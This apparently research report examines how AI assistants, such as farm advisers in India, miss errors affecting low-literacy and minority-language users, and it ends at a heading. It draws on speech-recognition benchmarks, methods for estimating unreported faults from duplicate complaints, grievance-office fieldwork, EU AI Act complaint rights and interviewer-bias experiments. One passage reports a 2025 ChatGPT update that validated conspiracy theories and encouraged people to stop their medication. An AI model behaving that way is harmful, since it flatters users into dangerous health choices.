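One older recognizer got a third of the words in Indian English wrong, which inflates that average. But even the most accurate of the 12 recognizers made about twice as many errors on Indian English (10.3%) as on General American (5.0%). Beck and colleagues had only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, so a few unusual voices could shift these numbers.

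The farmer in the invented example might well speak Bhojpuri or Maithili at home, since both are spoken in Bihar. If she made a six-word complaint and errors fell independently on each word, Gemini 3 Pro would transcribe all six words correctly about 69% of the time in Hindi and 17% of the time in Maithili. Real errors cluster, and many are harmless. Transcription lost the speaker's point altogether in a few Digital Green clips, and only part of it in another 11% or 12%. Muchai and colleagues' best model got only about 9% of letters wrong, so many of its wrong words must be close enough for a patient reader to work out.

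A speech recognizer with a low overall error rate can still be a poor choice if it gets the most important words in a question wrong. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Google's system had the lowest overall error rate in Hindi. When the researchers gave more weight to crops, pests and other farm terms, its error rate rose to 24.5%, compared with 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro run on the main speaker's voice alone.

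Speech recognition errors seem to depend more on a speaker's language and location than on gender, age or income. Bhogale and colleagues found average error rates of about 4% in one district and 44% in another. Rates were highest for people who had moved away from their own language region, reaching 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. Differences by gender, age and income were small, and recognition was slightly better for women and older people. By contrast, ICTworks' *Voice Isn’t Failing LMICs* (2026), an opinion piece from the language organization CLEAR Global, argues that young, male, urban voices dominate speech data and that rural women lose out. Both can be true, because Bhogale and colleagues recruited people through an online platform and may have missed these rural women.

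Some people's languages don't appear in such comparisons. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) lists 44 tribal and regional languages and dialects that its new recognizer for India covers and three competing systems do not.

Poor recording conditions can cancel the advantage of speaking a major language. On Singh and colleagues' newer set of farm recordings, four recognizers got 32% to 42% of the Hindi words wrong before any cleanup. The comparison with Bhogale and colleagues' 6% is loose, because they accepted alternative spellings and some of the models they tested were different, but noise from tractors, televisions and relatives trying to help clearly increases errors. A service that tests its voice channel on clean Hindi will badly overestimate how many spoken complaints it can transcribe.

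### Whether the gaps persist in the strongest models

These studies can't show whether today's leading models still serve these users worse when they make written requests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Reusens and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, and Zhou and colleagues tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters. GPT-4's small losses in 2024 suggest that a large penalty for being poor and foreign was not inevitable. But greater capability may not remove the gap by itself. Reusens and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were more sensitive to differences between native and non-native prompts than weaker models in the same families. Larger models in FABLE gave better answers overall, but the analysis doesn't test whether they narrowed the gap between fluent and less fluent users.

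The speech evidence is more recent and less encouraging. The evidence of Gemini 3 Pro's trouble with Maithili is from this April. In September, Singh and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash got 44% of words wrong on raw farm recordings in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, and 34% after their software isolated the farmer's voice.

Speech recognizers also do not improve steadily for everyone. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. For each collection, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight collections. Picking the worst accent makes the gap larger than most speakers would experience, but the instability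 is still worrying. In one collection, the error rate for the worst-handled accent rose by 65 points from one system to the next, while the error rate for standard accents rose much less. A service that switches recognizers could become unusable for some callers and also mistranscribe their complaints about the problem.

Providers could settle much of this by running their own tests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published many of the user biographies they tested, and rerunning them on a current model would take little work. The science questions are now too easy, since GPT-4 already got 96% of them right, so a farm or health service would do better to use its own hardest questions and descriptions of its actual users. Waiting for complaints could leave a gap undetected, since the users who get the worst answers may also report the fewest problems.

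## Estimating missing reports from complaint records

A low number of complaints from a group of users doesn't show whether a service makes few mistakes with them or they seldom report its mistakes. If users report ten faults in a month, there may have been only ten, or there may have been 100 and users reported a tenth of them.

Public databases of AI failures have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that these databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking organizations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts "track who publishes" and can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

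Cities faced this problem long before AI services did. New Yorkers report fallen trees, potholes and cold apartments to 311, the city's service for non-emergency problems. Surveys can show how many problems go unreported, but they are expensive. A city housing official cited a 2021 survey in which only 40% of tenants with heating breakdowns had complained to 311, according to citymeetings.nyc's *How do 311 complaint rates compare to detailed surveys* (2024).

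### What a second report adds

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a method that uses only the complaint record to estimate how readily people report problems. The method relies on duplicate complaints, which complaint offices often treat as clutter. During a nine-day cold spell in New York, most complaints about heat and hot water carried a "duplicate" label, according to City Limits' *How NYC closed tens of thousands of no heat complaints*. When officials closed the first complaint from a building, they closed the rest with it.

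Repeat reports of the same fallen tree show how readily people in an area report such things. If three more people call by the evening of the first report, few fallen trees in that area are likely to go unreported. If the tree lies there for a month after the first report and nobody else calls, other trees have probably fallen without anyone reporting them.

To put a number on this, Liu and colleagues estimate a reporting rate, which is how often people report a fault per unit of time, given that the fault exists. The basic calculation has four steps:

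1. Group all the reports that concern the same fault.
2. Start a clock for each fault at its first report, and leave that report out of the count. Every fault in the record has a first report, so counting it would make people look too eager to report.
3. Stop the clock when someone inspects or fixes the fault, or after a set limit, which was 100 days in the main analysis.
4. Add up the further reports and the clock time for all similar faults, then divide the reports by the time.

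In symbols, M further reports over a total observed time τ give an estimated rate of λ = M/τ.

The formula comes from treating reports as a Poisson process, which means that while a fault lasts, the chance of a report in the next minute stays the same, however many reports have already come in. The probability of the observed reports is then proportional to λ^M × e^(−λτ). The first factor increases with λ and the second decreases, and their product is largest at λ = M/τ.

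Because the daily reporting rate λ is constant, the wait for a fault's first report follows the same distribution as the waits between later reports. The method can therefore use the later waits to estimate the first, which nobody observed. If a fault stays in place, its first report takes 1/λ days on average. A fault that lasts T days goes unreported with probability e^(−λT).

The formula still holds even if inspectors hurry to a tree because five people have called about it. But the observation period can't end at the last report, because nobody knows at that moment that no more will come. Liu and colleagues simulated complaint records with a true rate of 2. The correct calculation gave about 2.0, while ending the period at the last report gave 8.6 to 9.0. A naive estimate from the number of known incidents ranged from 1.2 to 6.0, depending on how many incidents had occurred.

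The Poisson model makes strong assumptions. People must report independently of one another, the reporting rate must stay constant while the fault lasts, and faults that share an estimate must have similar rates. Liu and colleagues relax the last assumption with a regression that lets the rate vary with the type, severity and location of the fault.

### What the city records show

In New York, Liu and colleagues started with 223,416 requests about street trees that residents sent to the parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The department marks duplicates only among requests it inspects, and 81,638 incidents remained for the main analysis. In Chicago, they used 949,352 requests about street lights, potholes, water leaks and similar problems.

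People reported incidents of similar type and severity about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, and about twice as fast in Manhattan as a whole. For a hazardous tree in poor condition with the top risk score, the estimated time to a first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or sidewalks, which is harder to see, the estimates were 111 and 221 days.

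The timing of duplicates matters as well as their number. Inspectors typically reached incidents in Manhattan in 2.25 days, compared with 5.5 in Queens, which left less time for duplicates to arrive. Manhattan's incidents drew fewer reports each (1.12 against 1.31), so a simple count that ignored this difference in time would make people there seem slower to report.

The size of the gap is less certain. The main analysis allows for incidents that can never receive a second report, such as a personal request to have a tree pruned, and estimates that about two-thirds of incidents are of this kind. Without this allowance, the estimated rates for Manhattan and Queens are within about 3% of each other, and the estimated delay for the hazardous tree is about 12 days in both. Liu and colleagues prefer the main version because it better fits the large number of incidents with no duplicates. A team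 that uses the method should run it with and without the allowance before quoting a delay in days.

The link with wealth and education also varied between the cities. The table gives the change in the reporting rate for a one-standard-deviation increase in each neighborhood trait, taken one at a time.

| Neighborhood trait | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | +5% | −5% |
| Share with a college degree | +4% | −5% |
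| Share of white residents | +6% | 0% |
| Share of Black residents | −4% | −2% |
| Population density | +8% | +7% |

Richer and more educated neighborhoods reported faster in New York and more slowly in Chicago. Even in New York, the association between college degrees and faster reporting turned negative once the regression included income, race, age and renting. Liu and colleagues also cite research from India in which marginalized communities tended to use formal channels to reach the government, while dominant groups used informal ones. A service in Bihar therefore can't assume that its poorest users report least just because poorer New Yorkers seem to.

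Storms provided a check on the estimated delays, because they show roughly when trees fell. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on August 4, 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues took noon as the moment of damage and compared the actual wait for each first report with the predicted one. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the group averages agreed well (a correlation of 0.88). For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing groups of incidents than at predicting the delay for any one of them. The check also covers only trees that somebody reported within ten days, so it can't confirm how many trees nobody reported.

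### Comparing complaints with other records

None of the traits in the table measures language, but a 2017 study of New York heating complaints, which Liu and colleagues discuss, covered language proficiency. The study combined more than 20 million 311 requests with building, housing and census records. It predicted how likely each building was to have a heating or hot water violation, then compared the prediction with the number of complaints. The neighborhood traits associated with differences in the tendency to complain included language proficiency, socioeconomic status and household characteristics.

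The comparison may understate how much some neighborhoods under-report, because the city inspects most buildings only after a tenant complains. Where tenants never call, inspectors record few violations, and a model trained on those records may predict too few.

Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) returned to heating complaints with two methods in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*. One treats the true heating problems as unknown and estimates them from building features that shouldn't affect whether tenants call. The other uses only buildings with at least one call, and compares calls per apartment per day among buildings of similar size whose problems lasted a similar time. The two methods largely agreed on which neighborhoods under-report, which gave Boxer and colleagues more reason to trust both.

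An AI team would struggle to copy the method that relies on features of buildings, because it would need something that predicts how often the assistant is wrong but doesn't affect whether users complain. The language of the conversation is unsuitable because, although tests of speech recognition show that it affects errors, it probably affects complaints too.

Inspections that don't depend on complaints avoid this difficulty. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, used scheduled street assessments to predict potholes in Kansas City. They found that low-income and minority neighborhoods were less likely to report street conditions and nuisances, and prioritized more serious problems. If users of an assistant behave the same way, its complaint record will contain the fewest reports of small errors, even those that many people encounter. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes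 a later model by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that combined 9.6 million New York reports with a million government inspection ratings. They found that higher-income neighborhoods reported problems at higher rates.

Nearby reports can help estimate missing ones when there are no inspections. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) uses the fact that floods tend to cover neighboring areas, so a block with no reports has probably flooded too if the blocks around it reported floods. A similar method could work across the languages of one assistant. If Hindi speakers report a wrong dose and the Maithili version draws on the same document, a maintainer should check the Maithili answer without waiting for a complaint.

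### Two language versions of an assistant

Suppose a farm assistant is available in two languages, and its maintainers have matched all the complaints about the same fault. Assume also that an unreported fault disappears by itself after 30 days, perhaps because the advice applies to only one stage of the crop. The numbers below are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | 40 | 10 |
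| Fault-days observed after first reports | 400 | 100 |
| Further reports | 80 | 4 |
| Reporting rate | 0.2 a day | 0.04 a day |
| Average wait for a first report (1/λ) | 5 days | 25 days |
| Share of faults never reported (e^(−30λ)) | 0.2% | 30% |
| Estimated true number of faults | 40 | 14 |

The estimate for version B is its ten known faults divided by 70%, the share of faults that users report in time. Version A appears to have four times as many faults as version B, but after the correction it has just under three times as many. By the same formulas, faults in version B go unreported for a total of about 250 days, compared with 200 days in version A, even though version B has far fewer faults.

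An estimate based on four further reports is very rough. A standard 95% interval for a Poisson count of four runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, and using those limits in the calculation gives 10 to 36 true faults in version B. The result also depends on how long faults last. If their lifetimes varied at random around an average of 30 days, with some gone in a week and others lasting months, users would miss 45% of faults instead of 30%, and the estimate would rise to 18.

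Version B's low reporting rate may reflect fewer users rather than a reluctance to complain. If a faulty answer reaches 100 people a day in version A and 20 in version B, both versions get one report for every 500 times someone receives the answer, and the difference in users explains the whole gap. Population density probably plays the same role in the city data, since more people walk past each tree in denser areas. The maintainers would still be missing faults in version B, but encouraging its users to speak up wouldn't address the cause. If the gap remained after adjusting for traffic, they would need to ask users why, because fear, distrust and an unusable form can all produce the same rate.

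### Deciding which complaints are duplicates

An assistant may tell one farmer the wrong dose and the next the right one, in different words each time, whereas everyone who passes a fallen tree sees the same thing. Liu and colleagues say that their method works mainly for public problems that people come across independently. It doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. But the researchers think it could work for software bugs.

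An AI mistake that happens once in a private chat can't be reported by a second person, so the method suits faults with a lasting cause, such as a wrong figure in a source document or a speech recognizer that keeps transcribing the Hindi word for pesticide as "claim."

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) face a similar matching problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, where they estimate how likely a system is to fail in a way that testers haven't seen. They suggest, among other options, counting a failure as new only if existing fixes wouldn't address it. Suppose the assistant misreads the units in a table and gives one farmer a weak dose for green gram and another a weak dose for black gram. A single correction repairs both answers, so the farmers' complaints count as duplicates. This rule ignores differences in wording, but a maintainer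 has to diagnose the cause before applying it, and a complaint may be too vague for that.

Matching errors can badly distort the estimate. If the maintainers of version B failed to match its four further reports, they would record 14 separate faults and no duplicates, and the estimated reporting rate would be zero. If they put every complaint about a dose under one heading, unrelated complaints would look like duplicates, and the estimated rate would be too high.

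Repeat complaints from one person also push the rate up. If two of version B's four further reports came from people who had already complained about the same fault, the true rate would be 0.02 a day. Users would then miss 55% of faults, and the estimate would rise from 14 to 22. In New York, Liu and colleagues removed duplicates with a matching phone number, email address or full name. Treating every anonymous caller as a repeat of an earlier one barely changed their results.

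The phone-number filter could delete independent reports in a village where several families share a phone. But a health worker who reports the same fault for six patients may have noticed it only once. Maintainers could record who experienced the problem separately from who sent the report.

AI services have one advantage over a parks department because stored chats can show when a fault began. A maintainer can use the chats this way only after she learns that an answer is wrong. She can then search the logs for the first person who received it, count everyone who received it afterwards, and measure the delay directly.

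### Faults that nobody notices

A fault that users can't notice has a reporting rate of zero, so it never enters the record. The estimate of 14 faults in version B therefore includes only faults its users can notice, and it may leave out a fluent answer that gives a plausible but wrong dose.

A similar error occurs when users rarely notice some of the faults. Suppose a version has 20 faults that each last 30 days, with ten obvious ones reported at a rate of 0.1 a day and ten subtle ones at 0.005. On average, users report nine or ten of the obvious faults and only one or two of the subtle ones. Almost all the duplicate reports are then about obvious faults, so the estimated reporting rate is high and the estimated total is only about 12. Estimating each type of fault separately would help, but there may be too few reports of the subtle ones to do this.

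Complaints work best for faults that are easy to see and share. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how ChatGPT users complained online in April 2025 about an update that made it validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. That fault affected many kinds of users, and the posts about it were funny or alarming enough to share. A post about a wrong insecticide dose given in Maithili is unlikely to spread as widely. Dai, Raji and colleagues want AI systems to have public reporting mechanisms for finding patterns across many reports, and know of none in mainstream use. They leave open how such mechanisms should handle groups that report at different rates.

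A service that can't match duplicates can still compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what this comparison can prove under an assumed limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups. In the paper's example, one group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the users, and no group is assumed to send more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. That group must then suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

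Their test looks for groups that send unusually many reports, so it won't flag a quiet group. But the same equation shows how much harm a quiet group could be suffering. Suppose Maithili speakers are 20% of an assistant's users and send 10% of its reports. They appear to suffer harm half as often as the average user. But if they send a quarter as many reports per harm as users overall, they suffer harm (0.10/0.20)/0.25 = 2 times as often as the average user.

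An audit can find faults whether or not users notice them. Suppose experts check a random sample of version B's answers and find 12 faults, four of which users had already reported. That would suggest users report about one fault in three, so the ten faults they reported would imply about 30 in total, roughly twice the estimate from duplicates. Even 30 may be too low, because a random sample mostly turns up faults that affect many people, and users are more likely to have reported those already.

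## Field studies of complaint offices and hotlines

Complaint records can suggest that a group stays silent, but researchers have to ask its members to learn why. Most of this fieldwork concerns grievance redress mechanisms, the formal processes institutions use to receive, investigate and resolve complaints. Governments and aid agencies run them for programs such as water supply, cash benefits and road building, and many of the people they serve resemble those whom AI feedback channels miss.

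In *Grievance Redress Mechanisms in the Public Sector*, Pande and Hossain (2022) reviewed 181 documents, mainly about public services in poorer countries. They conclude that a mechanism needs people who are able to complain, officials with the authority and resources to respond, and published figures on what people complained about and how many complaints the office resolved. But most studies describe a mechanism without measuring its effect on the service, and researchers have looked more closely at how offices register complaints than at whether they resolve them.

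### Who complains

Educated people complain more, at least in countries where schooling is scarce. *Education, Complaints, and Accountability* (Botero, Ponce and Shleifer, 2013) used surveys of about 1,000 people per country, drawn from each country's three largest cities. Across 63 countries, about 16% of respondents had complained about a government service in the past year. College graduates were 5.1 percentage points more likely to have complained than people in the same country who hadn't finished high school.

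That question doesn't show who had something to complain about. A better comparison covers only the 5,005 people who said police or soldiers had physically abused someone in their household. About 47% said somebody had reported the abuse, and graduates were 8 percentage points more likely to say so than the least educated group.

In countries where children can expect more than 14 years of schooling, education made no difference to whether people complained about government services or police abuse. Botero and colleagues suggest that in such countries even people with little schooling know how to complain and are less afraid to. This may partly explain why education had no consistent link with reporting rates in New York and Chicago.

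Botero and colleagues infer from these results one reason why better-educated countries have better governments, even under dictatorships. Educated people complain more, and complaints raise the risk that a misbehaving official will be punished, so officials take fewer bribes and turn up for work more often. The surveys support the first step of this argument much better than the last. Each survey covers a single point in time, and the researchers say the data don't prove causation, although the gap between more and less educated people remained after accounting for income, trust, social status and gender. The surveys also leave out villages and small towns, where many low-literacy users live.

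If the inference is right, people who never complain can benefit from those who do. An official who stops demanding bribes after a complaint may stop demanding them from everyone. Similarly, correcting a wrong dose in an AI assistant's source document helps every farmer who asks about that crop. But complaints from fluent Hindi speakers won't reveal that the speech recognizer fails in Maithili.

Women often complain less than men, though not everywhere. Pande and Hossain report that the typical user of LAPOR, Indonesia's national online complaint system, is a man between 31 and 45 with a college degree and a private-sector job. Women receiving benefits in Ethiopia told researchers that they knew how to raise concerns but were afraid to, or didn't want to bother the staff. In Pakistan, women in a cash benefit program said that complaining at a public office was itself empowering, because they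 had never had a reason to deal with officials before.

### Fear and other reasons for silence

In an Indian study of banking complaints, many people dropped out even when they had help. The community media organization Gram Vaani and the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy surveyed more than 900 people in five states in 2020–21. Rohan Katepallewar and Vani Viswanathan of Gram Vaani report in IDR, an Indian development magazine, that 69% of respondents had not raised their grievances. About one in five didn't know how to, and over 30% cited bad experiences with bank officials.

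Trained volunteers then contacted 235 respondents who had wanted help with a complaint. Only 74 agreed to continue, and many refused for fear of repercussions. The volunteers filed those 74 complaints on a government portal, and 30 days later one person had received a call from the bank. The volunteers took 42 of the cases to the central bank's ombudsman, and after another 60 days six people had heard back.

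The volunteers could do most of the reading, typing and explaining, yet two-thirds of the people who wanted help still dropped out before filing. Katepallewar and Viswanathan don't say how many of these 161 people were afraid, and some may have lost interest. The respondents were mostly under 36 and came from Gram Vaani's own platforms, so the percentages may not hold for India as a whole. But the study is good evidence that making it easier to complain isn't enough for everyone.

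Fear may be especially hard to overcome when users share a phone. When the researchers called women who had taken the survey, male relatives often picked up, and most of the women who answered handed the phone to a man to discuss the bank account. An AI service that phones a woman about a bad answer may get her husband's opinion instead of hers.

The fear is often reasonable. Pande and Hossain cite a count of 450 attacks on users of India's right-to-information law by July 2020, including 87 deaths. Many of the people killed had been pursuing complaints about issues like mining, land or corruption, so these figures are weak evidence of the danger of reporting a wrong pesticide dose. The Pakistani cash program is more relevant, because some people there didn't pursue complaints for fear that they might lose their benefits. The farmer may have the same worry if the official who enrolls her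 in a subsidy scheme also runs the AI assistant.

A promise of anonymity helps only if it is kept throughout the complaint process. Mexico's cash transfer program Progresa had complaint windows that kept people's names private, but this protection ended when staff passed a grievance to another department. AI services face a similar problem because a usable report includes the conversation, which may identify the user. They could remove names and phone numbers before sending the report to a reviewer, though in a small village the details of the problem might still identify the user.

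Complaining as a group can also reduce the risk to any one person. India's rural employment program holds public meetings, called social audits, where workers can report missing wages together. In Andhra Pradesh, audits uncovered false entries in about 5% of the lists of workers, and several officials lost their jobs. A later study there found that repeated audits detected corruption well but showed no sign of deterring it. Many social auditors nevertheless believe wage theft has fallen. Farmers could review an AI assistant's answers in a similar meeting, so none would have to complain alone.

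### What helps people complain

MajiVoice, a system for logging and tracking water customers' complaints in Kenya, is one of the best-documented successes. The World Bank, the national water regulator and Kenyan water companies developed it, and Nairobi's water company adopted it first. Customers can complain at a counter, by phone, by text message or online, and each receives a reference number for checking progress. The software alerts staff to missed deadlines, and the regulator can see the figures and press companies to deal with overdue complaints.

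*MajiVoice Kenya* (Belcher, Abreu Lopes and colleagues, 2017) analyzed all 57,809 complaints logged in Nairobi up to early January 2015 and included phone interviews with 540 complainants. In about a year, monthly recorded complaints rose from roughly 400 to 3,794, and the share resolved rose from 46% to 94%. The average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 71 days to about 32.

Better record keeping probably explains some of the rise in complaints. The average number of staff logging in each week rose from 89 to 279 in late 2013, when recorded complaints were climbing fastest. Before that, clerks may have handled many complaints without recording them. The evaluation was also quick and had no comparison company, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of new pressure from the regulator.

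Customers made 75.7% of complaints at a counter and 21.2% by phone. Text messages, email and online routes together accounted for only 3.1%, mostly from younger and better-educated people. Belcher and colleagues conclude that the choice of channel wasn't decisive, because 77.2% of the complainants they interviewed would have complained some other way if theirs had been unavailable.

That figure gives too much weight to digital users, who made up half of the sample. Among people who had complained at a counter, only about half said they would have used another route. Weighting the answers by each channel's actual share of complaints lowers the overall figure to about 60%. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that closing the counters would have stopped many people from complaining, including many with little schooling. An AI service that offers only an in-app button may be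 missing the same kind of user.

In the six months from September 2013, the company received 5,487 complaints about bills and 32 about water quality. Good water may explain some of the gap, but customers can also spot a strange bill more easily than contaminated water.

The interviews covered only people who had complained, so they can't show who stayed away. *Tapping into Informality* (2015) draws on research with small-scale water vendors in three of Nairobi's largest informal settlements. It concludes that deep social and political inequalities severely limit what MajiVoice can achieve there.

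Organizations and informal helpers can reach some of the people official channels miss. In a Vietnamese road project, mass unions and other local groups supported a complaint process that resolved hundreds of disputes over land access, damage and compensation. In Pakistan's cash program, educated or well-connected neighbors, and sometimes charity staff, helped people understand what would happen to their complaints. Pande and Hossain also describe an Indonesian district where about 61% of people had internet access but few knew about the official complaint system. Residents complained through a radio show run by the local government.

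Helping people complain works better if the office can respond. A pilot in one district of Bangladesh strengthened both people's ability to complain and officials' ability to respond, and the number of complaints and the rate of redress rose. Egypt's cash transfer program received more than 270,000 complaints between 2018 and 2020. Staff revised their assessments of almost 100,000 complainants, who then became eligible for payments. By analyzing the complaints as a group, staff also found that the program had been recording disabilities incorrectly. Similarly, a complaint desk for an AI assistant needs a direct route to someone who can change the assistant's answers and check whether different complaints have the same cause.

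### Complaints closed without a remedy

Many complaint offices exist formally but barely function. Pfeil and Agarwal report in *Gaining Traction or Spinning Wheels* that 69% of the World Bank's 1,876 active projects had a grievance mechanism in September 2020. Only 70% of those projects, or about 48% of all projects, had evidence that the mechanism was receiving and processing complaints.

A high resolution rate may not mean that complainants got what they needed. In Nairobi, 59.5% of the people interviewed said the water company had resolved their complaint to their satisfaction, compared with an official resolution rate of 94%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the interviewees had complained within the previous four months and some of their cases may still have been open. A cash program in the Philippines reported a 91% resolution rate in 2017, but the monitoring group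 G-Watch questioned whether a "resolution" improved people's conditions.

India's central government has acknowledged this problem in its own system, the Centralized Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS). In June 2026, the minister responsible, Jitendra Singh, said that complaints had risen from about 200,000 a year when the present government took office to nearly 2.5 million. ANI's *AI-HI Hybrid Model for Grievance Redressal* (2026) reports that he credited the increase to the government's responsiveness. He may be partly right, but easier filing or more problems would also raise the number.

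Singh also said that the government formally closed most complaints, but that people often remained dissatisfied. Its response is a redesign that combines AI with human staff, because "AI alone may not be giving the optimal results." ANI's report includes no figures on whether satisfaction has improved. Language models can give worse answers to less fluent requests, so the government would need to check satisfaction separately for people who write poorly or use less widely spoken languages.

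Surveys of complainants can reveal problems that disposal rates don't show. Katariya, Advani and colleagues (2026), working for the consultancy MicroSave, surveyed low- and moderate-income people in several Indian states who had filed grievances about financial services. They found persistent gaps in accessibility, timeliness, transparency and responsiveness. Because the survey included only people who had filed a grievance, it can't show how many others never did. In Gram Vaani's study, more than two-thirds of respondents had never filed one.

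Inviting complaints and then ignoring them can make matters worse. Pande and Hossain cite research from India in which failed complaints deepened people's grievances and led some to withdraw from dealing with the state. They recommend publishing what people complain about and how many cases the office resolves, partly because officials face little outside pressure to act when this information is secret. An AI service could publish the same figures, but it should not count an apology as a resolution. A complaint that the assistant gave a wrong dose, for example, should count as resolved only when the assistant gives the correct one.

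Complaint staff also need a way to handle problems outside their remit. Benefit offices often receive many complaints from people the program excludes, and staff who can't help them may become demoralized. An AI farm assistant would probably hear about fake seed and late subsidies as well as its own wrong answers. Pande and Hossain suggest passing such complaints to someone who can act on them and including them in the published figures, because they can reveal problems that the office wasn't set up to handle.

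### Legal rights to complain about AI

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, gives people a right to complain to the relevant regulator, called a market surveillance authority, if they have grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work. The article does not oblige AI providers, or the deployers that use their systems, to accept complaints themselves.

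Article 85 has applied since August 2, 2026, the general start date in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated this October. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that this year's amendments left Article 85 in place. But a wrong answer isn't necessarily an infringement, and some of the Act's duties don't apply yet. The rules for one large group of high-risk systems, listed in Annex III, don't start until December 2, 2027.

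The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the EU AI Office's online form for complaints about systems that only the Office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, along with those built into very large platforms or search engines. The bank says affected individuals and consumers may use the form. National authorities handle complaints about other systems, which would generally include a farm assistant that a charity built on another company's model.

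PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must give their names and describe the alleged infringement in detail. A separate tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider. A frightened user, or one who can say only that the medicine didn't work, would have trouble meeting these conditions.

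Rules for particular industries can require companies to accept complaints directly. Indian regulators require financial institutions to have a formal channel for users' concerns, and Kenyan water companies must develop complaint procedures to meet the conditions of their licenses. A bank that used a chatbot for customer service would presumably have to accept complaints about it too. A free farming assistant may fall outside any such rule, and its provider could then choose whether to accept complaints from users.

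## Experiments on how low-literacy users are asked for their opinion

A service that asks users about its answers can reach people who would never complain, but many of them will say that everything was fine. Response bias is the gap between what people think and what they tell the person or system asking them. *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (2021) describes several forms of it in rural interviews. In close-knit villages, people may give answers their neighbors would approve of. They may also agree with whatever the interviewer seems to want to hear, hoping to please him and bring benefits to the community. The farmer in Bihar might praise a free assistant for the same reason, because she wants to keep it.

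### Praise for the interviewer's own product

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how strong this bias can be. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India: 250 auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite science institute. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She falsely told each man that one phone used her new video player.

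Of the 200 men in this experiment, 103 preferred the clip on "her" phone and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The other 56 correctly said the clips looked the same. The ratio was highest, at 35 to 7, when a foreign interviewer questioned drivers through a translator. With an interviewer who had grown up in the neighborhood, it was 19 to 9, and 22 of the 50 drivers saw no difference. The gap between those two ratios could be due to chance.

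In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Each row of the table covers 50 men.

| Respondents | Who presented the poor clip as her own | Chose poor clip | Chose good clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
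| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The first row shows that most drivers could see the difference. The 27 to 19 majority for the foreign interviewer's poor clip could be chance, but the rise from 4 to 27 almost certainly isn't. If the two interviewers had run separate studies, they would have reached opposite conclusions about which player drivers preferred. A larger sample would only have given the foreign interviewer a more precise estimate of a biased answer.

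The translator was present whenever the foreign interviewer met drivers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the interviewer's status from the effect of a second person listening. Both interviewers were women and all the respondents were men. Bangalore's rickshaw drivers usually have some high-school education, so the result applies to illiterate people only if the bias comes mainly from differences in status. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

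Many men gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical clips. One student praised the "better frame rate" of the interviewer's clip. Dell and colleagues conclude that respondents seemed to believe what they said. If so, promising anonymity wouldn't remove the bias, because these men weren't hiding a different opinion. But the interviewer had asked them to explain their choice, and some may have made up a reason out of politeness.

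Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the product and to ask for facts more than opinions. An assistant that asks "Was my answer helpful?" does neither. A caller from a farmers' group could instead ask the farmer how many capfuls of insecticide she put in the tank and whether the caterpillars died. Maintainers can compare the dose she reports with the stored conversation and the insecticide label, whatever she thinks of the assistant. She knows the dose at once but can't judge the result for several days, so the two questions should be asked at different times. If the call comes weeks later, she may have forgotten the dose.

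A team could also measure its own response bias by copying the second experiment. It would play users two recordings of the same correct answer, one slightly muffled, and tell half of them that the muffled one is the team's new version. If those users prefer the muffled recording more often than the others do, the difference shows how much loyalty to the team distorts their answers. Until a service has done something like this, its satisfaction scores are weak evidence that its advice is good.

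### Hearing other people's criticism

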